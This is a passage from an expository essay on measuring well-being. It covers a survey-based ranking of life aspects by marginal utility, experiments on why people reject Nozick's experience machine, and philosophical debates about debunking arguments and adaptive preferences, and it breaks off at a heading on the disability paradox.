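A respondent rates three aspects of her past year from 0 (the lowest possible level) to 100 (the highest), then makes six choices between pairs of them. Suppose Ruth rates her physical health at 58 and her satisfaction with her life at 70. A question might offer her a rise in health to 62 or a rise in satisfaction to 76 and ask, "Which option do you think you would choose?" Each change is a random amount between 1 and 8 points, and she is to assume that the rest of her life stays the same. In about half of the questions, both aspects get worse and she picks the loss she would prefer. She can also tick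 a box to say that a choice makes no sense, for example because she has no children or because the two aspects always change together.

These questions avoid the main problem with pension records, because Ruth has to click on an option and can't end up with one by default. But her click doesn't change her health or anything else.

### From choices to the value of a point

The marginal utility of something is how much a little more of it is worth to a person, given how much she has already. If Ruth is indifferent between 2 more points of health and 6 more points of satisfaction, the two gains are worth the same to her:

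$$2M_{\text{health}}=6M_{\text{satisfaction}},\quad\text{so}\quad \frac{M_{\text{health}}}{M_{\text{satisfaction}}}=3$$

A point of health is then worth three times as much to her as a point of satisfaction. A single choice gives only an upper or lower limit on this ratio, but several together can narrow it down. If she chooses 2 points of health over 5 of satisfaction, the ratio is above 2.5, and if she chooses 7 points of satisfaction over 2 of health, it is below 3.5.

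Since people contradict themselves, Benjamin and colleagues used a random utility model. In their version, the chance that someone prefers a gain of $\Delta_A$ points on aspect A to a gain of $\Delta_B$ points on aspect B is

$$P=\Phi\!\left[\frac{\ln(M_A\Delta_A)-\ln(M_B\Delta_B)}{\sigma}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ turns its input into a probability using the normal bell curve and $\sigma$ measures how erratic the person's answers are. With a ratio of three to one, Ruth is equally likely to choose 2 points of health or 6 of satisfaction. If the survey offers her 4 points of health instead, the health gain is worth twice as much as the other, and she takes it 76% of the time if $\sigma$ is 1 or 92% of the time if $\sigma$ is 0.5.

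Because the sizes of the changes vary at random, an analyst can separate Ruth's values from her carelessness by looking at how abruptly her choices switch as the offers change. Her estimated ratio is three whether she switches abruptly at three to one or gradually around it, but a gradual switch shows that her choices are more erratic. The model gives consistent people more influence over the averages.

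### Family, money and health

Benjamin and colleagues have since revised the paper. In the abstract of the May 2025 draft, they reported 3,358 respondents and over a million choices. In the revised abstract, they report 896 respondents and over half a million choices. The change is smaller than it looks, because the draft's main estimates already came from the 896 people who had answered questions on all 126 aspects. The tone has changed more. In the draft, they suggested that current theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. They now call happiness, life satisfaction and meaning "all important", but report that people put family, money and health first, "not necessarily in this order".

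The detailed figures that follow are the draft's, for those 896 people. Benjamin and colleagues set the value of a typical aspect (the geometric mean of all 126) at 1. They also had software group the aspects by the meaning of their descriptions, and averaged the values in each group:

| Group of aspects | Average value of one point |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
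| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

Happiness and life satisfaction, as worded in standard survey questions, scored between about 1.6 and 2, so people valued them more than most things on the list. Concerns about status came near the bottom. In conference slides on the project, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) list the top ten aspects, all of which concern loved ones. The first three are the health of one's children, of one's spouse or partner, and of one's parents and siblings.

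Children's health, which the draft estimates from parents' answers alone, has a value of 67. This figure is much less certain than the ranking. The survey never offered gains that differed by more than eight to one, so no parent could show directly that she valued one point of her child's health as much as 67 points of something ordinary. The estimate comes from how rarely parents chose the other option, and from chains of comparisons through aspects of middling value. Both depend on the model's assumptions about how people err. The figure also depends on what else is on the list, since adding a hundred trivial aspects would lower the typical value and raise the 67. Comparing two named aspects avoids this second problem. A point of children's health was estimated to be worth roughly 33 times as much as a point of life satisfaction.

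The ranking stays much the same when the question changes. In a separate survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked people how important each aspect was to them, and their answers correlated with the estimates at 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). When they asked how much people would give up to get more of an aspect, the correlation was 0.93. This agreement doesn't rule out a bias that affects all of the questions.

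### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may distort what people say they want. Few parents would want to admit to a researcher, or to themselves, that they would rather out-earn their neighbours than have a healthier child. *The Social Desirability Atlas* describes the bias as a pervasive threat to survey data and warns that the usual remedies can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive.

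Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the bias and subtract it. They asked respondents whether people would downplay how much they wanted each aspect for fear of looking bad. Aspects with high scores on this question tended to have low estimated values. The scores accounted for 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the estimates. Removing that part left the order of the aspects largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order.

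Although the figure is only 15 per cent, the adjustment is large at the extremes. The predicted gap in logarithms is 2.69, a factor of about 15, between the aspect people would be least likely to downplay, such as their children's health, and the one they would be most likely to downplay, such as having a higher income than the people around them. The correction therefore greatly changes the estimate of how far family ranks above status, but barely affects the claim that it ranks higher.

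The correction may also remove too much. Parents both want healthy children and approve of wanting them, so subtracting everything that goes along with approval removes some of the real wish. The revised abstract allows for this by giving a range, from estimates that take answers at face value to estimates that "(over-)correct" them. However, the question was about hiding wants that look bad, so it would catch people exaggerating wants that look good only indirectly. It is somewhat reassuring that feeling generous ranked 107th out of 126 and doing one's duty 103rd, since people who cared only about looking good would have put both much higher.

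### Having less or caring more

People differed a great deal in what they valued, but mostly not along demographic lines. Men and women gave nearly the same average values, except that women put more weight on not feeling anxious. Values did not differ significantly by education or systematically by income. Democrats gave more weight to women being treated fairly, and Republicans to their culture and traditions being honoured. Benjamin and colleagues used a strict test, highlighting an aspect only when the two groups' margins of error did not overlap. With 896 people, this test could miss real differences between smaller groups.

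Individuals within a group varied much more. Even for happiness and life satisfaction, where people agreed most, about two thirds of people valued a point between half and twice as much as the typical person did. The spread was wider for many family aspects.

Suppose Ruth values one more point of financial security far more than her neighbour does. This may be because she has less of it or because she cares more about it. Benjamin and colleagues treat the first as a difference in supply and the second as a difference in demand, and they distinguish the two by how much people already have.

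If people have the same tastes but some find security harder to get, those with the least security will value another point of it the most, so levels and marginal utilities move in opposite directions. Now suppose everyone has the same opportunities but some people care more about security. They will keep giving up excitement, say, for more security after others have stopped. They end up with more security and still value another point of it more than others do, so levels and marginal utilities move together.

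For many aspects of life, including many related to health and money, the people with the lowest ratings valued an improvement most. This suggests that people differ mainly in how much they already have, rather than in how much they value the aspect. Older respondents also put more weight on physical health, probably because they had less of it. To check this interpretation, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to think of people who don't much want more of an aspect, and to judge whether those people already have plenty or don't value it. The judgements loosely fitted the pattern in the ratings, with a correlation of 0.41.

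The distinction matters to anyone deciding whom to help. If Ruth rates her financial security at 30 because secure jobs are scarce where she lives, helping her get one could do her a lot of good. If her neighbour rates his at 30 because he would rather spend his time surfing, a similar programme would do less for him. But the method measures only the values people have now, so it would record his indifference as a difference in taste whether he never cared much about security or stopped wanting it after years of failing to get it.

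### How big is a point?

The result that family outranks happiness depends on comparing one point of each, and the two points may not be the same size. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the problem with fruit. Whether someone values grapes more than watermelons may depend on whether she compares them by the piece or by the pound. For goods in shops, one can compare a dollar's worth of each, but a good relationship with one's sister has no market price.

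A parent who reads "lowest level possible" may think of a dying child when the question is about her children's health, but of a bad winter when it is about feeling happy. Her scale for health then covers a much wider range, so each point on it is a bigger change, and she would value a point of health more even if she cared no more about health than happiness in general.

As a check, Benjamin and colleagues repeated the analysis using standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings of an aspect are spread, instead of points. This could have changed the order. Suppose a point of A is worth 6 and a point of B is worth 4, so A comes first. If ratings of A have a standard deviation of 10 points and ratings of B have one of 20, a standard deviation of A is worth 60 and one of B is worth 80, so B comes first. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.992, because the aspects differ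 far more in value per point than in spread. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on which of these two units is used. This doesn't make either unit neutral, since moving ahead of a given share of other people may not be equally good in every part of life.

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found substantial differences of this kind among about 3,350 online workers, and the differences were correlated with demographics. These differences are a bigger problem for the supply and demand analysis, which compares one person's ratings with another's, than for the trade-offs. If Ruth squeezes all her ratings into the range from 40 to 60, each of her points stands for a bigger change, but this applies equally to health and happiness, so the ratio between them stays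 the same.

### Who answered, and what was at stake

The respondents were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Compared with the American population, they were more likely to have finished college, and less likely to be Black or Hispanic or to have a household income above $120,000. Of the 5,970 people who completed the first survey, the main analysis includes only the 896 (15%) who passed the quality checks and finished nine further rounds. For those rounds, they were offered $1.50 for 12 to 15 minutes' work, or $6 to $7.50 an hour before bonuses, according to the consent form reproduced in the *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

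The draft reports that better-off respondents had much the same priorities as poorer ones. This is some evidence against the idea that people who accept such pay value financial security because they are short of money. But the survey included few rich respondents and nobody outside the United States, so its ranking is poor evidence of what people in general want.

The choices were also imaginary. Benjamin and colleagues defend them with experiments on shopping, including one on beef steaks, which found that people exaggerate how much they would pay for a product but not how much *more* they would pay for a better one. This is encouraging because trade-offs between small gains are closer to the second kind of question. But shoppers have eaten steak before and know roughly what a better one is like. It's much harder to imagine one's sense of purpose rising from 61 to 65 with everything else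 unchanged. In the draft, they concede that people may be unable to imagine some of the changes fully, and propose testing the method on real decisions.

Even a respondent with a perfect imagination is reporting what she thinks she would choose, which may not match the ranking she endorses. Ruth might accurately predict that she would take the more enjoyable year over the healthier one, and wish that she wouldn't.

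### From wants to an objective

A government could use these numbers to judge a reform. Suppose, with invented figures, that a point of financial security is worth 6 to people and a point of life satisfaction is worth 2, and that a reform raises average security by 5 points but lowers average satisfaction by 6. The index changes by $6\times5-2\times6=18$, so the reform counts as an improvement. A government that tracked only life satisfaction would reject it. The Hebrew University's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025), a press release about the study, recommends the approach to governments and hospitals as a way to compare "apples and oranges". The economists themselves have at times been more careful. In 2020, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues wrote in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that such measures were not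 yet ready to compete with the traditional ones.

Democracy is a bad example for the press release to use. The instructions in the web appendix told respondents to judge "public" aspects, such as the state of the nation, only by what they meant for themselves and their loved ones. To illustrate this, respondents were asked to imagine moving to one of two copies of the Earth, both of which would go on existing whatever they chose. Someone who would go to prison for free elections could therefore give them a low value, because she and her family would manage well enough without them. The draft takes the low values for national and global public goods as a sign that altruism carries less weight than family and security, even though respondents were told to leave altruism towards strangers out of those answers.

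The inference from wants to well-being has a similar weakness. Benjamin and colleagues note in a footnote that philosophers distinguish preference from value, desire, well-being and the good life, but they expect the differences to be small in their surveys. This is plausible for sleep or freedom from pain, because people mostly want these for their own sakes and know what they are like. It is least plausible for the top-ranked aspects. If Ruth follows the instructions exactly, she chooses between better health for her son and more happiness for herself, assuming that his recovery would not change her own feelings. Choosing his health then means accepting less happiness for herself. People who accept all the paper's data could still disagree about whether this choice makes her better off. A hedonist would say that she has made herself worse off for her son's sake, while someone who thinks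 that well-being consists in getting what one prefers would say that she has gained. Hausman and McPherson would not treat her choice as evidence about her well-being, because they trust preferences as evidence only when people are pursuing their own interests.

Ruth may not follow the instructions exactly. She may picture her son getting better and herself sleeping soundly again, in which case her answer includes some happiness. Even the standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction leave room for this kind of mixing, so Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people whether they had their families in mind, as well as themselves, when they gave their ratings. If people mix the aspects in this way, the low rank of happiness is weaker evidence that they care about much besides happiness.

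A government that adds up everyone's index also has to decide whether to count wants that concern other people. When a married man with two living parents recovers from an illness, his better health counts four times in the total, once in his own index and once each in those of his wife and parents. The same recovery counts only once for a man with no family, so a hospital that followed the total would treat the married man first. His relatives' wishes are real and belong in the survey, but the government would need a separate moral argument to count them when deciding who gets treated.

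## Why people reject the experience machine

In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, people gave up a few points of imagined happiness for other things. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a much larger trade: giving up your whole ordinary life for a happier one that isn't real. Most people say they would refuse. Philosophers long treated this refusal as proof that a good life takes more than good feelings, but since 2010 several of them have run experiments to find out why people refuse.

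### Nozick's argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a user's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floated in a tank. She would believe it was all really happening, except during a short break every two years, when she would choose her next experiences. Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in for life. He tells them to assume everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

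Robert Nozick expected most readers to refuse to enter the machine. He thought people want to do things, not just to experience doing them. They also want to be brave or kind, and it is hard to see how someone floating in a tank could be either. Finally, he thought they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have built.

His target was the hedonist view that only pleasure and pain matter to a person's well-being. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they take to be the best version of the argument against it. Slightly simplified, it runs:

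1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it. (This is a stipulation.)
2. Most reasonable people would refuse to plug in, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. (A survey can check this.)
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that reality matters to them for its own sake. (This is an inference from a choice to a motive.)
4. The best explanation of why reality matters to so many people is that contact with it is good for them in itself. (This is an inference from a motive to a value.)
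5. So hedonism is false.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi notes that a cruder version of the argument deduces what is valuable from what most people value, which is the move from "is" to "ought" that Hume criticized. He points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that people who don't are mistaken. An inference to the best explanation avoids this error but is open to rival explanations.

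Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one prefers can reach Nozick's conclusion without the inference from motive to value. On that view, the machine would be bad for Ruth simply because she doesn't want to be in it. But it would then be good for the minority who do want to be in it, which many people who find Nozick's argument convincing would deny.

### People who are already in the machine

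To find out why people refuse, an experimenter can change one suspected cause, hold the values at stake fixed, and see whether their preference changes. If Ruth refuses because she values reality, her choice shouldn't depend on whether she starts inside or outside the machine. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the story so that people already connected choose whether to leave.

The suspected reason people reject the experience machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The same bias may also help keep workers at their employer's default pension contribution. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. Because the items were handed out at random, about half the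 students should have preferred the other one.

Felipe De Brigard tried the reversed story on American undergraduates in "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?" (2010). The students were to imagine that an official tells them they have spent their lives connected to a machine by mistake. A blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), quotes the apology: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay connected, with their memory of the conversation erased, or go back to their real lives. De Brigard told different groups different things about what those lives were like. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three groups, and a fourth group heard that life outside was nothing like the one they knew:

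| What students heard about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like their life so far | 41% |

We learn little from the prison result, because a hedonist and someone who values reality could both prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is much more informative, because neither love of pleasure nor love of reality explains why half the students turned down the artist's life, which is real and presumably more enjoyable. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have had so far, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions risk aversion as another possible influence, which would also fit the Monaco case, since the students know their present lives and have heard only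 one sentence about the other.

However, each group had only about 24 students. The margin of error on the Monaco figure is about 20 percentage points, and it differs by only one student from the 54% in the group that heard nothing. De Brigard also didn't give Nozick's original story to any of his students, so he had no baseline of his own to compare his results with.

The reversal doesn't remove status quo bias either. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that it makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying connected. Even so, 54% chose reality when they started in the machine, compared with 84% who chose it when they started in reality, in a later survey in New Zealand. These figures suggest that the starting point affects people's choices but doesn't fully explain them.

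If the American and New Zealand students are alike, the method that Goldin and Reck used for pensions implies that 54% would choose reality from either starting point, 16% would choose the machine from either, and 30% would stay where they are. Among the 70% whose choice doesn't depend on the starting point, about three quarters favour reality. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because the students who returned to reality in De Brigard's scenario gave up only more of the same life, whereas Nozick promises a much happier one in the machine.

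### What is best for Boris

In the New Zealand survey, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the story each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 preferred reality. Weijers also asked for their reasons, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others mentioned duties to other people. Philosophers did this as well in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, where one answered that "Gf would be sad".

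Weijers tried to write a version without these distractions. In it, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students to assume that the machine works perfectly, ignore the effects on everyone else, and say what would be best for Boris himself. Of the 77 students, 55% chose the machine.

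The share favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points, from 16% to 55%. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) uses the intermediate versions to break down this rise. Removing distractions accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a life split evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change isolates the effect of the status quo. It had almost the same effect in an earlier run in 2011, with 60% of 124 students favouring the machine when the stranger's life had been split and 48% of 93 when it hadn't.

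Asking about a stranger should also weaken attachment to the status quo, because a student has no stake in Boris's present life. But people who choose for someone they know nothing about may choose pleasure because almost everybody likes it. When they choose for themselves, they know that they care about things like finishing a degree or raising a child. If so, asking about a stranger hides something that matters to people's lives instead of removing a bias.

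### Attachment to particular people

Suppose Ruth refuses the machine because she doesn't want to leave her son. Her preference for the status quo isn't obviously irrational. Basil Smith made this objection to De Brigard in 2011. When he asked a more varied group of people in two countries to imagine leaving the machine and starting a new life, 71% chose to stay. Smith thought they were sensibly keeping things they valued, such as their relationships. Weijers's own reversed story has the same complication, because a philosopher who visits reality meets his father and finds that he isn't the person he knows as Dad.

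*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports two surveys that test this explanation. In one, 140 American online workers considered a machine that would give them much more enjoyable lives, including contact with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, none of whom would be real. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 workers read the same story with the added detail that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines and could no longer be reached. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

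The 26-point difference suggests that many people who reject the machine want to keep the people they love more than they want reality in general. That weakens Nozick's explanation, but it gives hedonism little support. The machine would have given Ruth every *experience* of being with her son, so if she refuses for his sake, she cares about something besides experience. Another possible reason for the difference is that if everyone Ruth trusts has chosen the machine, she may take this as a sign that it is a good choice.

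Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were more interested in virtual reality, were more likely to say that they should plug in. He warns that some of these links may be due to chance, because he did not correct for testing so many variables.

### The pill

In an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people chose pleasure when they were offered a machine, and 53% did when they were offered a pill. Part of the difference may be that people are used to taking pills but not to floating in a tank. If so, much of the resistance to Nozick's machine is a dislike of unfamiliar technology.

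But the pill also changes the values at stake. Buscicchi argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it makes people feel better without altering their perception of the world. After taking it, Ruth would still have her real son and her real job, though her feelings might no longer fit what was happening to her. She would lose much less contact with reality than in the tank, so someone who values reality should find the pill more acceptable, and Nozick could have predicted the shift.

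A fairer test of the effect of familiarity would offer the same complete illusion through a pill and through a machine, so that the loss of reality stayed the same and only the delivery method changed.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

The answers about Boris also don't show whether the 55% value reality. Rowland points out that they may value it and still think Boris should give it up, because he would gain so much pleasure. Similarly, someone can think that money matters in choosing a job and still take the job that pays less.

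Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and gave it to 81 online workers. Seventy-three of them (90%) said he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Boris had again spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so attachment to the status quo can't easily explain the result.

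It looks like strong evidence that people value reality, but Weijers and Nicholls object that reality costs nothing in this version. They call this the freebie problem. Let $p$ be the probability that someone gives to the claim that contact with reality is good for Boris in itself, $r$ how much it would be worth to him if the claim is true, and $d$ the extra pleasure he would get in the machine. A careful chooser picks reality whenever

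$$p\,r>d.$$

When the two lives are equally pleasant, $d=0$, and anyone who gives the claim any chance of being true should pick reality, even if they are 99% sure that hedonism is true. Weijers and Nicholls add that a similar test would work against other theories. Someone who thinks that well-being consists entirely in satisfied desires should still choose the happier of two lives with equally many satisfied desires, in case happiness also matters.

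Rowland asked people to explain their choices. Most said that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference which life Boris chose. This suggests that their choices were more than a cautious hedge, but the evidence is limited because people often make up reasons after an intuitive choice, and the survey didn't offer "no difference" as an option.

The two results for Boris are consistent. Almost everyone thinks that he should take reality when he gives up no pleasure for it, and slightly under half think that he should take it even when he gives up a great deal. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have used the second result to deny that any widespread intuition opposes their view. But if hedonism were true and people could recognise what is good for Boris, nearly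 all of them should have chosen the machine, and 45% did not. Weijers himself concluded in 2013 that the result is not strong evidence for or against hedonism and similar theories.

### Debunking a preference

When De Brigard attributes people's refusal to status quo bias, he gives a debunking explanation, an account of a preference's cause that removes a reason to treat the preference as evidence of value. Such an argument has two premises and a conclusion:

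1. People have the preference because of cause C.
2. C would produce the preference whether or not its object was valuable.
3. So the fact that people have the preference is no evidence that its object is valuable.

Experiments like De Brigard's provide evidence about whether C causes people to refuse the machine. The premise that C has nothing to do with value needs separate support, so it matters whether people are attached to what is familiar or to their children. Even if both premises are true, reality might still be good for Ruth, because the argument shows only that her refusal gives us no reason to think so.

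A cause can also explain only part of a preference, which weakens the preference as evidence without destroying it. Suppose that without status quo bias, refusing the machine would be as good evidence as Ruth's statement that she wants to stop smoking, with an 80% chance of refusal if reality is valuable and a 20% chance if it isn't. A refusal would then multiply the odds that reality is valuable by four. If the bias raises these invented figures to 90% and 60%, a refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The experiments with Boris suggest that something like this is happening, because attachment to the status quo changes some answers but leaves many others the same.

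Matthew Silverstein (2000) offers hedonists a different debunking explanation. He argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to live in the real world. In ordinary life, people who lose touch with reality usually end up miserable, so a creature that sought only happiness might well come to want reality for its own sake. That desire would then be a good guide to happiness except when the alternative is Nozick's machine. The idea is attractive, but nobody has shown that pleasure has this much influence over what people want.

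### Street's evolutionary argument

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the most sweeping argument of this kind in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She starts by observing that natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. Parents who cared about their children's survival left more descendants than parents who didn't, and most people now think they have strong reasons to look after their children.

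Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She asks realists how these independent truths relate to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our judgements. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our judgements were mostly right. She compares this to letting the wind and tides steer a boat and hoping to arrive in Bermuda. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who were good at recognising what is valuable, but Street thinks biologists have a simpler explanation. Caring for children spreads through a population because it keeps children alive, whether or not there is any independent truth about children's value.

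Evolution can explain both the preference for reality and the preference for pleasure. An ancestor who was content with imaginary food would have starved, so evolution would have given us a strong attachment to real things even if only pleasure mattered. An ancestor who didn't mind burning her hand would also have done badly, which explains why we like pleasure and dislike pain. If hedonists argue that an evolutionary origin discredits the preference for reality, they should accept that it also discredits the preference for pleasure, and then hedonism is no better off than its rivals.

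Some hedonists answer that pleasure is a special case, because anyone who has been in pain knows directly that it is bad. Ruth does know what a pain is like from feeling it. But evolution would probably have led her to judge that the pain is *bad for her* whether or not there was an independent truth for that judgement to match.

Guy Kahane makes a general version of this objection in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011). He argues that if evolutionary arguments work at all, they lead to radical scepticism about value, so no one can use them to discard a few moral views and keep the rest. They would then count equally against every preference, so they couldn't help us choose between them.

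Street, who is not a sceptic herself, concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what people value. On this view, Ruth doesn't need to worry that her evolved love of her son fails to match some independent fact, because there is no such fact. She can still reject some of her preferences, but only by judging them against other things she cares about.

Status quo bias is a more useful debunking explanation because it is selective. It predicts that people will favour whichever life they already have, which experimenters can test by changing the starting point. Ruth might hear about these experiments, see no reason why her starting point should matter, and set aside that part of her reluctance. But she would be relying on a value judgement of her own, and if Street's argument counted against her other values, it would count against that judgement too.

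## Contentment under deprivation and after disability

The experience machine experiments suggest that people become attached to the life they already have, which is more worrying when that life is a bad one. If a woman who has never had enough to eat tells an interviewer that she is content, a government that relies on her answer will spend its money elsewhere. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has, and many think such preferences are poor evidence of what is good for people. But people with serious disabilities also often say they are content, and some object when others explain their answers away.

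### The widows of Singur

A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area around Singur, near Calcutta (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Amartya Sen later used the survey to compare widows with widowers, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the figures from his account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. Among widowers, 45.6% ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent".

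Indian widows tended to be short of food and medical care, so Sen did not believe they were healthier. He concluded that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate" had reduced their complaints.

The figures show only that the widows complained less about their health than the widowers did. They don't compare anyone's answers with a medical examination, so Sen's conclusion depends on separate evidence that the widows were in poor health. The widows may also have differed in age from the widowers, or been reluctant to complain to a stranger. No widow described her health as "indifferent", which seems odd and may mean that the two groups understood the word differently. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have felt worse once nobody was looking after them, which could explain some of the gap.

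Sen has firmer evidence that Indian women in general were deprived, and it doesn't depend on whether anybody complains. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) reports about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America and 102 in Africa, but only 93 in India. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Sen attributes much of the shortfall to unequal care.

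Later studies of health in India also give reasons to distrust self-reports. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This may have little to do with resignation, since people often can't feel high blood pressure. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) comes closer to Sen's point. It used objective indicators of illness and disability to study how older people rate their health, and found that the region a woman lived in generally affected how she perceived her health.

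Self-ratings are still worth collecting. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in most studies people's ratings of their own health helped predict who would die, even after researchers accounted for other information. The two findings are compatible because people who rate their health lower may well be sicker than others with similar expectations, while comparisons between groups with different expectations can still mislead.

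### How low expectations keep people deprived

Sen thinks deprived people often have good reason to want little. They may be used to inequality, or see no chance of changing it, and modest desires spare them disappointment. A village woman asked about her own welfare may answer by describing her family's. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replied that hunger and illness are bad for the woman whether or not she thinks of her welfare as separate from her family's.

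Her low expectations can also make her worse off. Sen describes a household as a bargain in which husband and wife both gain by cooperating but must divide what they produce. If the wife gives little weight to her own well-being, she is likely to settle for a smaller share. A ministry that took her contentment as proof that the division was fair would be relying on the same low expectations that helped make her share smaller.

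Sen proposed judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as reading or being well nourished. White (2013), in *Beyond the grumpy rich man and the happy peasant*, quotes his remark that a grumbling rich man may be less happy than a contented peasant but has a higher standard of living. White still values what the peasant says, and argues that people's perceptions are most useful when researchers consider them in their own right, not as substitutes for objective facts. Her surveys in rural India and Zambia include questions about what people feel able to do, such as whether they could manage if someone fell ill, and a woman who calls herself happy might still answer no to that question.

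### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe one way preferences adapt. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that wanting something out of reach is painful, and that people relieve the pain by ceasing to want it, without noticing the change.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate changes of character. Suppose Ruth can't afford to travel, and decides to take up gardening and learn to enjoy staying at home. She has chosen her new preference and can give reasons for it. If she instead finds one day that travel seems overrated, her preference may be a case of sour grapes, or she may have learned something. Elster suggests that preferences based on learning tend to last, whereas adaptive ones reverse when circumstances do, as with someone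 who prefers the city when living there and the country after moving.

He also offers a test for whether necessity shaped a preference. If Ruth wants to stay at home and is free to travel, necessity can't have shaped her preference. The test can't show that necessity did shape a preference, because someone with no alternative may have wanted the same thing anyway.

Nussbaum objects that Elster's account covers too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she stopped wanting it when she saw that she couldn't be. She hadn't planned the change and had no alternative, but it was probably good for her. Most people also stop wanting to fly like birds. The account also covers too little, because a woman who grew up believing that good food was for men may never have wanted it in the first place.

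### Which adaptations matter

Nussbaum thinks the weight we should give a person's contentment depends on what they have stopped wanting. She describes Jayamma, an Indian brick worker who didn't protest when women earned less than men for heavier work, and village women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not consider themselves malnourished. These women had adapted to lacking things that she thinks everyone has a right to.

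Nussbaum's test therefore requires a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, literacy and political liberty. If habit has taught someone to want an item on the list, that preference counts in choosing basic political principles, but it doesn't count if habit has taught her not to want the item. Nussbaum argues elsewhere that Sen's more general appeal to freedom is too vague to make this distinction, because some freedoms are trivial and others are bad.

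Nussbaum justifies the list mainly by an independent argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires. The unequal treatment of two equally habitual preferences would look unfair if preferences were supposed to be the evidence, but she gives desire a smaller role, as a check on the list and a sign of respect for people. To limit the paternalism, she asks governments to secure opportunities without forcing anyone to use them.

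Serene Khader proposes a narrower definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She regards a preference as inappropriately adaptive when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for that flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better conditions. The last criterion is a prediction, so a development agency can find out if it was wrong.

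Khader also warns against mistaking a bargain for a distorted preference. A woman who accepts less food than her husband may want enough food as much as anyone, but fear he would otherwise leave. She would learn nothing new from a lecture on her rights, but an income of her own might change what she does. Khader thinks even people whose preferences have adapted can usually reason well about their lives, so outsiders should work out with them what to change.

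### The disability paradox

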